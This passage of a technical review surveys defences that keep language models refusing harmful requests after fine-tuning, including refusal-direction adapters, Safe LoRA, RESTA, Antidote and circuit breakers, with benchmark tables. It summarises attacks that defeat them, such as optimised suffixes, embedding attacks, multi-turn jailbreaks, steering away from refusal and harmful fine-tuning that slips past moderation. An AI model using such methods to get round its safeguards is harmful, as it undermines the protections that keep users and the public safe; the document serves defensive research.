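The suffix test is fairly demanding because the researchers optimised new suffixes against each edited model. SPECTRA almost eliminated successful suffix attacks on the Gemma variants, but the suffixes still worked nearly half the time on two of the Llama variants. The success rate of another attack, TAP, rose from 8% to 10% on the finance version of Gemma.

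The low rate of false refusals is impressive compared with plain activation addition, which raised it by 89 to 98 points on the same models. But the test was easy, because the 1,000 harmless instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless prompts used to compute the refusal direction. The researchers also tuned the strength for each variant, along with the number of dimensions that $\Pi$ keeps. A host would have to repeat some of that tuning for every customer's model.

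### An audit of public variants

Variants published online are more diverse than those researchers train for experiments. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested 20 models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, against the four chat models they are related to. They favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed refusals, so the averages don't represent public variants in general.

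The 15 benchmarks cover safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better, so a model that refuses fewer harmless requests scores higher on over-refusal. The table shows how many points the variants lost on average compared with the original chat model, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Original model | Variants | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
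|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

On average, these variants lost more general ability than safety. One of the eight models counted as Llama 1B variants is the base model, which Meta released without the chat model's training. Excluding it reduces the average losses to 3.1 points for safety and 0.6 for cyber misuse.

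The averages also hide large differences between models. A Llama variant that its publisher had trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points on safety, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's description. A Qwen variant trained to call software functions gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so it seems to have become more reluctant to answer requests of any kind.

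The audit may understate the damage because Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. Roh and colleagues found that such a prompt could restore most of the refusals their audio models had lost. A customer might run a variant without such a prompt.

### A detachable patch, and what it costs

Han and Takahashi then tried to repair the variants with a patch that they call the Safety Direction Adapter. For each layer, they compute a direction $v$ from the original model and the weight change

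$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

This has the same form as SPECTRA's edit without $\Pi$, but it applies to every layer at a low strength ($\lambda$ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones). Because $\Delta W$ has rank 1, it fits the LoRA file format, and a host can attach it to a variant or remove it like any other adapter. The host computes $\Delta W$ once for each original model.

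The next table gives the average change, in points, after attaching the adapter. A negative number for over-refusal means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Original model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
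| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The adapter made all four groups safer on average, but all four also refused more harmless requests. This drawback was greater for the two larger models, and on the 27B model it cancelled out the benefit with the four scores weighted equally. Even among the Llama 1B variants, three of the eight scored lower overall than before.

A stronger patch made the trade-off much worse. With one direction for all layers and $\lambda$ set to 1, the Qwen 1.7B variants gained 26.8 points on cyber misuse and lost 21.8 on over-refusal.

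The adapter's effect on over-refusal depends partly on which harmless prompts are used to compute the direction. The standard adapter subtracts the average activation on prompts from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks. Han and Takahashi replaced these with ordinary Alpaca instructions and retested two variants on which the adapter had increased over-refusal. On the first, the standard adapter had lowered the over-refusal score by 4.8 points, while the Alpaca version raised it by 1.2. On the second, the change went from a 4.2-point loss to a 4.5-point gain, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

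They also ran SafetyLock and RESTA, an earlier method, on the Llama 1B variants under the same conditions. RESTA takes the difference in weights between the original model and a deliberately unsafe copy of it, then adds that difference to each variant.

| Method | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
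| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock's directions still made the variants safer, but they increased refusals of harmless requests far more than Zhu and colleagues had measured. The over-refusal benchmarks here contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a constant push toward safe answers is most likely to affect. The model was also much smaller than any in SafetyLock's main tests.

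This comparison probably favours the adapter. Han and Takahashi computed their direction from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and scored all the methods on the rest, while SafetyLock and RESTA used data that their designers had released. Han and Takahashi also ran SafetyLock at only one strength, and a lower one might have produced fewer false refusals. The general-ability column is not very informative, since the variants scored only 7.3 out of 100 before any repair.

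The scoring is a bigger concern, because the three language models that judged each reply all agreed on only 22.4% of replies. When the researchers rescored the same replies with one judge at a time, the safety gain on the small models became a loss under some judges. Differences of two or three points between methods are therefore not reliable. All the prompts were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the adapter would work against someone who kept revising their requests.

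### How far refusal directions drift

Zhu and colleagues justify reusing the original model's directions by showing that fine-tuning barely changes the activations involved. For the most effective of the 24 heads they steered in Llama 3 8B, they compared the distributions of activations before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, stayed below 0.00001.

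Han and Takahashi found much more variation. They computed a refusal direction at a middle layer for each of their 20 models and measured its cosine similarity to the original model's. The similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama 1B models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the Qwen 1.7B models.

The lowest scores may come from models that weren't trained from the chat model. Three of the Llama 1B models scored 0.18, 0.40 and 0.41, while the other five scored at least 0.86. One of the three is the base model. The other two were probably trained from it, because their weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model's do. If so, their directions never matched the chat model's, and their low scores aren't the result of drift. SafetyLock's variants, by contrast, all started from the chat models.

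Some drift is probably real. The Qwen variant for calling functions had a cosine of 0.71 although its weights had changed by only 0.1%, and a Llama 8B variant whose maker had removed its refusals had a cosine of 0.77 after a change of 0.3%. But the cosine is also sensitive to the method, and choosing a different layer or averaging over more tokens changed it by about 0.5 for several models. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because one used a single head's activations on safe and unsafe answers, and the other used the residual stream on harmful and harmless requests.

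The cosine did not predict whether the adapter would help. The Llama variant at 0.18 gained 6.5 points on the four-score average, while a Qwen variant at 0.97 gained 0.1 and a Llama variant at 0.98 lost 1.8. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation was no stronger than about 0.3 in either direction. A high cosine also didn't mean that a variant had stayed safe. The Qwen variant at 0.97 had lost 13.5 points on safety.

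Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that a model can have several usable refusal directions. The original model's direction could be one of these in a fine-tuned variant, which would explain why it can work there even when a new search of the variant yields a different direction.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested whether refusal vectors taken from models in four families after an early stage of training could steer later versions of the same models. The vectors kept working after every kind of further training except one, amplification forward steering. Newly computed vectors also worked less well after that training, which suggests that the models had become harder to steer, not that the direction had moved.

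These methods all apply the direction to a finished model. If a developer edits the weights before fine-tuning instead, the fine-tuning may weaken the edit's effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this by editing the weights to remove refusals and then training the models further. Some refusals returned, although the training had not reversed the edit. An edit that made answers shorter lasted better. After further training, the edited models' short answers averaged 59 tokens, compared with 96 for models without the edit. An edit that strengthens refusals might also fade, but the experiments did not test one.

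### Limited transfer, and transfer to other models

Han and Takahashi cite *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that refusal directions transfer poorly. But Du, Li and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, between base models and the same models after chat training, in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. A refusal direction computed from the base model had limited effect in the chat model, while one computed from the chat model worked in the base model. Truthfulness directions were similar in both and transferred well.

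This makes sense if chat training creates much of the refusal mechanism. Nobody has trained the base model to refuse, so its direction may capture little of what the chat model later learns. A hospital's variant normally starts from a chat model that already refuses, so Du and colleagues' successful transfer from chat model to base model is the more encouraging comparison. That transfer is also consistent with the adapter's gains in the Llama 1B base model and in one of the two variants that probably came from it, although the other variant's overall score fell by 2 points.

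A host can't just copy the refusal direction from one model family to another. Han and Takahashi measured a cosine of about −0.05 between the refusal directions of Llama and Qwen, which is close to the value for two unrelated directions. Each developer trains its model from a different random start, so the 500th number in a Llama activation has no particular connection with the 500th number in a Qwen one. Even within the right family, the host has to test which layer works best. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal directions in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, reports that steering had unstable effects in the early layers of Qwen3 8B.

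A refusal direction can still transfer between model families if it is translated for the new model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reconstructs a refusal direction for a new model from the representations of other models. In one example, steering Mistral away from refusal made it write a campaign that mocked overweight people, while steering it toward refusal made it apologize and decline. This shows that the translated direction can change Mistral's behavior, but one prompt isn't enough to show how reliably it does so.

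Developers also compress models to run them on cheaper machines, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Chhabra and colleagues report that Chhabra and Khalili used steering vectors in 2025 to make compressed models safer. Compression changes the weights without new training data, but it can still alter the activations that a stored vector acts on, so a host would need to test the vector on the compressed version too.

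## What can a company that hosts fine-tuning do to keep refusals intact?

A host can act to preserve a model's refusals before, during and after fine-tuning. Suppose a clinic uploads 1,000 example conversations to teach a hosted chat model to summarise medical notes. The host can screen the examples, add some of its own, limit what the training changes and edit the finished weights. It also controls the prompts, steering and filters applied when the model is in use.

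### Screening the uploaded examples

As described earlier, Microsoft screens customers' data before training, and both Microsoft and OpenAI test the finished model. Screening should stop a customer who uploads openly harmful examples. But checking examples one at a time can fail. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers can get harmful training past a host's content moderation. Screening also does little against harmless data that weakens refusals, such as the polio vaccine question in Roh and colleagues' audio study.

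Research on the later stages therefore tends to assume that some harmful examples get through. *Surgery* (2026), for instance, assumes that the host can't separate them from the rest of the upload. It also assumes that the host has two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful requests with safe replies and the other pairing harmful requests with harmful replies.

### Adding safety examples to the training

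The host can mix some of its safe replies into the clinic's data, so that the model practises refusing while it learns to summarise. A handful of examples can be too few for a large dataset. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and it then answered 95.8% of harmful requests. Adding ten safety examples cut that to 1.2%. Adding ten to about 50,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions lowered the rate only from 86.7% to 80%. They measured these rates by searching the replies for refusal phrases, so the exact figures are rough.

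The examples also need to resemble the requests that people will later make. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on school maths problems, with and without 2,483 safety examples. Most of the safety examples were single-sentence requests for help with something harmful. Adding them cut the attack success rate on similar test requests from 11% to 0.25%.

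The safety examples worked less well on 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended with a harmful question. The original model answered 4 of these, the model trained only on maths answered 22, and the model trained with safety examples answered 14. A clinic's model might have a similar gap for harmful requests written like medical notes.

### Limiting what the training can change

A host can instead penalise training for moving the model too far from the original. One such method, LDIFS, compares the internal features of the two models and adds their difference to the loss:

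$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times \text{drift}$$

A larger $\lambda$ holds the model closer to the original, but it can stop the model from learning the customer's task. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a mix of maths problems and harmful examples, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. They measured the harmful score, the share of replies to harmful requests that a moderation model flags. LDIFS lowered it from 77.8% to 68.5%, but maths accuracy fell from 21.9% to 6.1%. With a learning rate ten times higher, LDIFS lowered the harmful score by only 1.3 points. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, also reports that existing defences fail when fine-tuning continues.

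A narrower penalty could apply only to the first few words of each reply, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found that harmful training changes the model most. If training raises the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.5, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 6.2. For a later word that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, it is 0.6. Penalising this quantity in the opening words would strongly resist the switch from refusing to answering, while leaving the clinic's model free to learn the rest of a summary. It would do less to prevent replies that open with a refusal and then provide harmful content, which Tian and colleagues found in their coding model.

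Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, take an almost opposite approach, called Buffer-and-Reinforce. Before any customer arrives, the host trains a removable LoRA adapter that makes the model answer harmful requests. It keeps this adapter attached and frozen during the customer's training. With it attached, the model already predicts harmful answers well, so harmful examples in the upload produce little loss and the customer's adapter learns little from them. The host then removes the first adapter, which restores the original refusals, and merges in another trained to strengthen them.

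The method depends on the first adapter working well. When Ham and colleagues trained it on 100 examples, the final model's harmful score was 20.8%, compared with 8.4% when they used 5,000. The host also has to guard the adapter, because anyone who obtained it along with the model could use it to remove refusals.

### Projecting the update with Safe LoRA

Other methods let the training run normally and repair the result. Safe LoRA starts from the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. For each layer, the host computes

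$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. If the customer's training changed the layer by $\Delta W$, the host compares $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. When their cosine similarity is below a threshold, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$.

Suppose an update has only two numbers, and chat training changed only the first, so $C$ keeps the first and sets the second to zero. $C$ turns an update of (3, 4) into (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.35, the host leaves this update alone. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24 with (1, 0), so the host replaces it with (1, 0). In a real layer, chat training changes many directions by different amounts, and $C$ mostly shrinks parts of the update instead of deleting them.

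Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on 1,000 dialogues to summarise, mixed with 100 harmful examples. On Llama 2 7B, it cut attack success from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summary score from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model scored 34% on summaries, so a customer would have kept nearly all of the improvement. Ten safety examples did almost as well on Llama 2, with 10.3% attack success, and slightly better than Safe LoRA on Llama 3 8B.

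Safe LoRA needs no training data and little computation, but the host has to choose the threshold that decides which layers to project. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3. $V$, the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's, contains everything that chat training taught the model, including how to follow instructions as well as when to refuse, so keeping an update close to $V$ doesn't guarantee safety.

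### Adding back a safety vector, or removing weights

RESTA is designed to isolate safety more precisely. It adds back a safety vector $\delta$, the difference in weights between the original model and an unsafe copy. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) made the copy by training Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful questions with answers. The copy remained helpful in other ways, so $\delta$ should mostly reflect safety.

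They assume that a customer's training adds a useful change, $t$, and takes away some amount, $\lambda$, of the safety vector. Adding back an amount $\gamma$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + t - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta$$

If training removed 0.5 of the vector, adding 0.5 restores it exactly. If training removed 0.8, the model is still missing 0.3. If it removed only 0.2, the model has more of the vector than it started with and might refuse too much. The host doesn't know $\lambda$, the fraction that training removed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues added 0.5 for every model.

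LoRA training raised the share of harmful replies from 2.2% to 33.6%, averaged over five training sets that covered instructions in three languages, coding and maths. RESTA reduced the share to 13.2%. For models trained with full fine-tuning, RESTA reduced it from 22.2% to 4.7%. RESTA didn't change the LoRA model's maths score, but it lowered the coding score from 15.9% to 14.6%.

The 100 questions used to compute the safety vector came from the same benchmark, so these results probably overstate the protection. On a separate benchmark, RESTA still reduced harmful replies from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA training. The protection was weaker in Vietnamese, where the models gave harmful replies 27.4% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the original model. *LSSF* (2026) describes a variant that adds back only the main components of a safety vector.

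Antidote removes weights instead of adding to them. The host runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the inputs it receives. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 2 (score 1.0) therefore ranks above a weight of 0.8 with inputs of size 0.5 (score 0.4). The host then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually the top 20% in Huang and colleagues' tests.

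The researchers describe these as harmful parameters, but their results give limited support for that. When they chose the weights using harmless data instead, the average harmful score was only 1.1 points higher. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing weights that matter for many kinds of reply. Removing more weights also lowered accuracy on a task of classifying film reviews, from 93.4% with 10% of the weights removed to 80.1% with 25% removed.

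### Adding a safety prompt after training

Once the clinic's model is running, the host can steer it toward refusal, as SafetyLock does, or use a filter, which the clinic's training doesn't change. The host can also add a safety prompt, but how well this works depends on whether the prompt was used during training.

Lyu and colleagues found that leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards damaged refusals less than including it in both training and use, even though the second approach keeps the format the same. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their own machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, both on school maths. All figures are percentages, and the harmful requests come from four categories chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them.

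| Safety prompt | Llama 2: maths solved | Llama 2: harmful requests answered | GPT-3.5: maths solved | GPT-3.5: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from training and use | 33.4 | 11.0 | 72.7 | 22.8 |
| Present in training and use | 33.5 | 18.1 | 73.1 | 27.0 |
| Added only after training | 30.0 | 1.1 | 72.4 | 4.5 |
| Original model with the prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 0.8 |

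Adding the safety prompt only after fine-tuning preserved most refusals and lowered Llama 2's maths score by about 3.5 points. The researchers think fine-tuned models lose the most safety on inputs formatted like their training data, so a safety prompt that was absent from fine-tuning changes the format and preserves more of the original behaviour. Training with one safety prompt and then switching to another still weakened refusals noticeably, so the host should keep all such prompts out of the training data.

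The pattern also held for Mistral 7B and for two other training sets. On one of them, a collection of medical conversations similar to the clinic's case, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time when the prompt was present in both training and use, and 1.5% of the time when it was added only after training. These tests are from 2024, but Roh and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that a safety prompt restored nearly all refusals in their fine-tuned audio models.

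Lyu and colleagues assumed that the customer was honest and that the attacker could only write prompts. A safety prompt may work less well when the customer is hostile. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a safety reminder was much weaker than SafetyLock. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that the safety prompt would also make the clinic's model refuse more harmless questions, which a maths test wouldn't show.

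### Comparing the remedies

Ham and colleagues ran several of these methods on Llama 3 8B under the same conditions. Each fine-tuning job used 1,000 examples, some of them harmful. The harmful scores in the table come from models trained on maths problems. The accuracy column comes from models trained to classify news stories, using data that was 10% harmful. The last column gives the computing time each method added to a job, which took 3.9 minutes without protection.

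| Defence | Harmful score, no harmful data (%) | 10% harmful data | 50% harmful data | News accuracy (%) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Safety examples | 7.9 | 19.6 | 66.3 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| LDIFS | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 72.5 | 3.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 79.8 | 0.9 |
| Antidote | 22.2 | 27.2 | 49.8 | 82.3 | 2.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 0.3 |

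For an honest clinic, safety examples look like a good choice, since they had the lowest harmful score on harmless data, reduced accuracy only a little and added little time. They offered little protection when half the data was harmful. LDIFS gave much better protection at that level, but it lowered accuracy on the news task by 15 points. Antidote averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across three training runs, so a host couldn't rely on it for any single job.

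Buffer-and-Reinforce did best overall, although it needs about 30 minutes of preparation, once for each original model. Ham and colleagues both designed it and ran the comparison, so the result needs independent confirmation. They prepared the adapters with harmful data from a different dataset than the harmful data in the customers' uploads, which makes the result more convincing. They tested only models with 4 to 13 billion weights.

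Maths accuracy would have been a poor measure of how much each defence reduces the benefit of fine-tuning. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the unprotected model solved 69.0% of the maths problems, while the model with Safe LoRA, which undoes part of the training, solved 73.3%. The training may therefore have taught the model little that it didn't already know.

RESTA wasn't in this comparison. Han and Takahashi tested it alongside SafetyLock and their own adapter, but not Safe LoRA or Antidote, so the two comparisons can't be combined into one ranking. The methods' original papers don't help much with ranking them either, because they started from different models. Bhardwaj and colleagues started from a chat model that gave harmful replies 2.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues did their own safety training on base models, and their unprotected model had a harmful score of 52.3%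 even after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) independently tested Safe LoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, training four Llama and Qwen models on four harmless tasks. For each method, they tried several settings and picked the most accurate version, as a customer probably would. On Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, Safe LoRA cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the same model trained on science questions, it lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised harmful replies from 3.6% to 6.7%. A host would therefore need to check Safe LoRA's effect on each customer's model.

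That check can raise false alarms. After training on multiple-choice questions, some Qwen models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge flagged many of those letters as unsafe. A host might block a clinic's harmless yes-or-no classifier for the same reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the replies are according to a language model, so testers can tell when a model has stopped writing coherent answers.

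## How do circuit breakers work, and what do they withstand?

Safety fine-tuning makes a model likely to open its reply with a refusal, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an adversary gets it past that opening. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed training that diverts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text, whether or not it recognised the request as harmful. A user can disguise a request for a phishing e-mail in many ways, but the model still has to write the e-mail, and the training targets the activations that occur while it does.

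The main circuit-breaker method is called representation rerouting. A model trained this way often breaks off into meaningless text, so it can fail to give a harmful answer without saying that it refuses.

### Rerouting harmful text

The developer starts with two identical copies of a model, freezes one and attaches LoRA adapters to the other. Both copies read the same harmful text, and the training compares their activations at chosen layers, here layers 10 and 20. The rerouting loss is

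$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen copy's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the trained copy's. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

If the cosine similarity is 0.9, the two activations point in nearly the same direction, the loss is 0.9, and training keeps pushing them apart. If the cosine is −0.1, the loss is 0 and training stops pushing them apart. Without ReLU, training could keep lowering the loss by driving the new activation toward the exact opposite of the old one. Zou and colleagues only want the two to be perpendicular, so that later layers no longer receive the signal they used to continue the harmful text.

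On harmless text, a second loss keeps the trained copy close to the original:

$$L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

This retain loss is the distance between the two activations. If training moved an activation from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the loss would be 1. The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

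Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weights on rerouting and retaining start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. A cosine of 0.9 on harmful text and a distance of 1 on harmless text would contribute 6.75 and 2.5 to the loss at the halfway point, but 4.5 and 5 at the end. Early training mostly disrupts harmful text, and later training gives more weight to protecting harmless text. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

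An uncensored language model wrote the harmful examples. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous. Because Meta had already trained Llama to refuse, the researchers removed the requests from its harmful examples, so that the training would reach the activations that occur after a refusal has failed. Removing the requests lowered average attack success across six kinds of attack from 5.8% to 2.5%. The researchers also added refusals to the harmless set. Leaving these out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.0 to 7.7.

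A developer using this method has to anticipate the kinds of harmful output, but not every attack. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strong within that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

### The original tests

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of requests and attacks. They scored the responses with HarmBench's automatic judge and checked its judgements by hand. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after rerouting.

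| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Translated requests | 34.1 → 7.3 | 19.3 → 3.5 |
| PAIR (prompts revised by another model) | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Reply already started with a compliant opening | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
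| Activations steered away from refusal | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

The drop for replies that had already started is the clearest evidence for the method's central idea, because ordinary safety training offers little protection once a reply has begun. The researchers also compared Llama's activations with those of the original model as it processed the opening of a harmful reply. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity between the two fell sharply before the model had generated any text of its own.

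None of these attacks appeared in the training data, although the researchers chose the training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. They also compared the rerouted Mistral with R2D2, a version of Mistral trained specifically to resist GCG. GCG succeeded slightly less often against R2D2, at 7.8%, but the average attack success rate against R2D2 over all ten tests was 31.7%. R2D2 also scored only 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5 for the rerouted model and 7.6 for the original.

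Rerouting barely reduced the models' general ability. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama. On 500 harmless requests that people had sent to GPT-4, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Llama's refusal rate nearly tripled, but Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

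The method also worked on a model that accepts images. A safety prompt cut that model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 77.4% to 12.0%, but made no useful difference when the researchers optimised the image to produce compliance. Under that attack, compliance was 96.2% with the safety prompt and 14.3% with rerouting. In a third setting, where Llama could call software functions such as sending an e-mail, rerouting reduced harmful calls from 58% to 8% of requests, and from 82% to 14% when the program forced the model to start with a function call.

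### Reading harmfulness instead of rerouting it

A host could also leave the activations alone and watch them. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same harmful and harmless text, then ran them on every token as the model wrote. If a probe flagged any token, the program stopped the reply and substituted a refusal. For a fair comparison, they set the probes' thresholds so that the false alarms on harmless requests roughly matched the rerouted models' refusals. These are the average attack success rates over five of the tests, in per cent:

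| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The neural-network probe performed almost as well as rerouting, and on Mistral it did slightly better against altered embeddings. It also gives the user a clear refusal instead of gibberish. But the attacks did not take the probe into account, so these results probably overstate its robustness. An attacker with access to the weights can also run the model without the probe, whereas rerouting is part of the weights.

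Reading a model's activations may not predict harmful answers better than reading its text. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes an exploratory test of monitors that predicted from a small Qwen model's hidden reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. The best activation probe scored 0.696, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a monitor that read the reasoning as text did about as well or better. The probes read the activations of a second model that had been given the reasoning, so probes on the original model might do better.

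### Stronger tests

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) tested the same two models with stronger attacks on the input embeddings. Attack success rose from the reported 15.7% and 9.6% to 100% for both models.

An input embedding is the vector that a token becomes before it enters the model's first layer. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed vector, so an adversary who can only write prompts can choose only from that list. So can a customer who fine-tunes through a host, because the host still converts the customer's text into vectors. Someone who runs the model themselves can skip the text and feed in any vectors, including ones that match no token. If circuit breakers fail an embedding test, this therefore matters mainly for models with open or stolen weights. For a hosted model, the failure is more of a warning, since it shows that some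 inputs get past the rerouting but not that any text would produce them.

There is also evidence that text alone can defeat circuit breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an attack that adapted to circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Most attacks in the original tests were existing methods not designed to target circuit breakers, which may explain much of the difference in results. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the same pattern across many defences, with some vulnerability remaining whenever the tests adapt to the defence.

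Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model replies. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the rerouted Llama in longer conversations. Across 200 automated conversations about ten harmful goals, the attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original Llama. The 3.8% average from the original tests isn't directly comparable, because each of these conversations allowed up to ten turns and ten retries. A language model judged the results, and the researchers didn't always agree with it. Even so, the rerouted Llama had clearly lost most of its advantage over the original.

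To find out why, they trained a probe on the rerouted model's activations during single exchanges, and it classified 99.9% of new tokens from such exchanges correctly. They applied it to the final, harmful replies of five successful conversations. The more of the earlier conversation they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens the probe classified as harmful, although the reply was the same.

This is a problem for the argument behind circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against any attack because they assumed that the activations behind a harmful output do not depend on what prompted it. In these conversations the activations did depend on the prompting, and those behind harmful replies were much like those of harmless text. A host relying on probes trained on single exchanges would probably miss the same replies.

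### The cost of wider coverage

If the training data is too narrow, a developer can add longer conversations to it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for three models in *X-Boundary*. It worked well against multi-turn attacks, but the models refused far more harmless requests. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over three kinds of multi-turn attack and over four sets of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous.

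| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| | X-Boundary | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 59.2 | 8.2 |
| | Circuit breakers | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| | X-Boundary | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 53.2 | 12.1 |
| | Circuit breakers | 12.8 | 45.6 |
| | X-Boundary | 14.5 | 19.8 |

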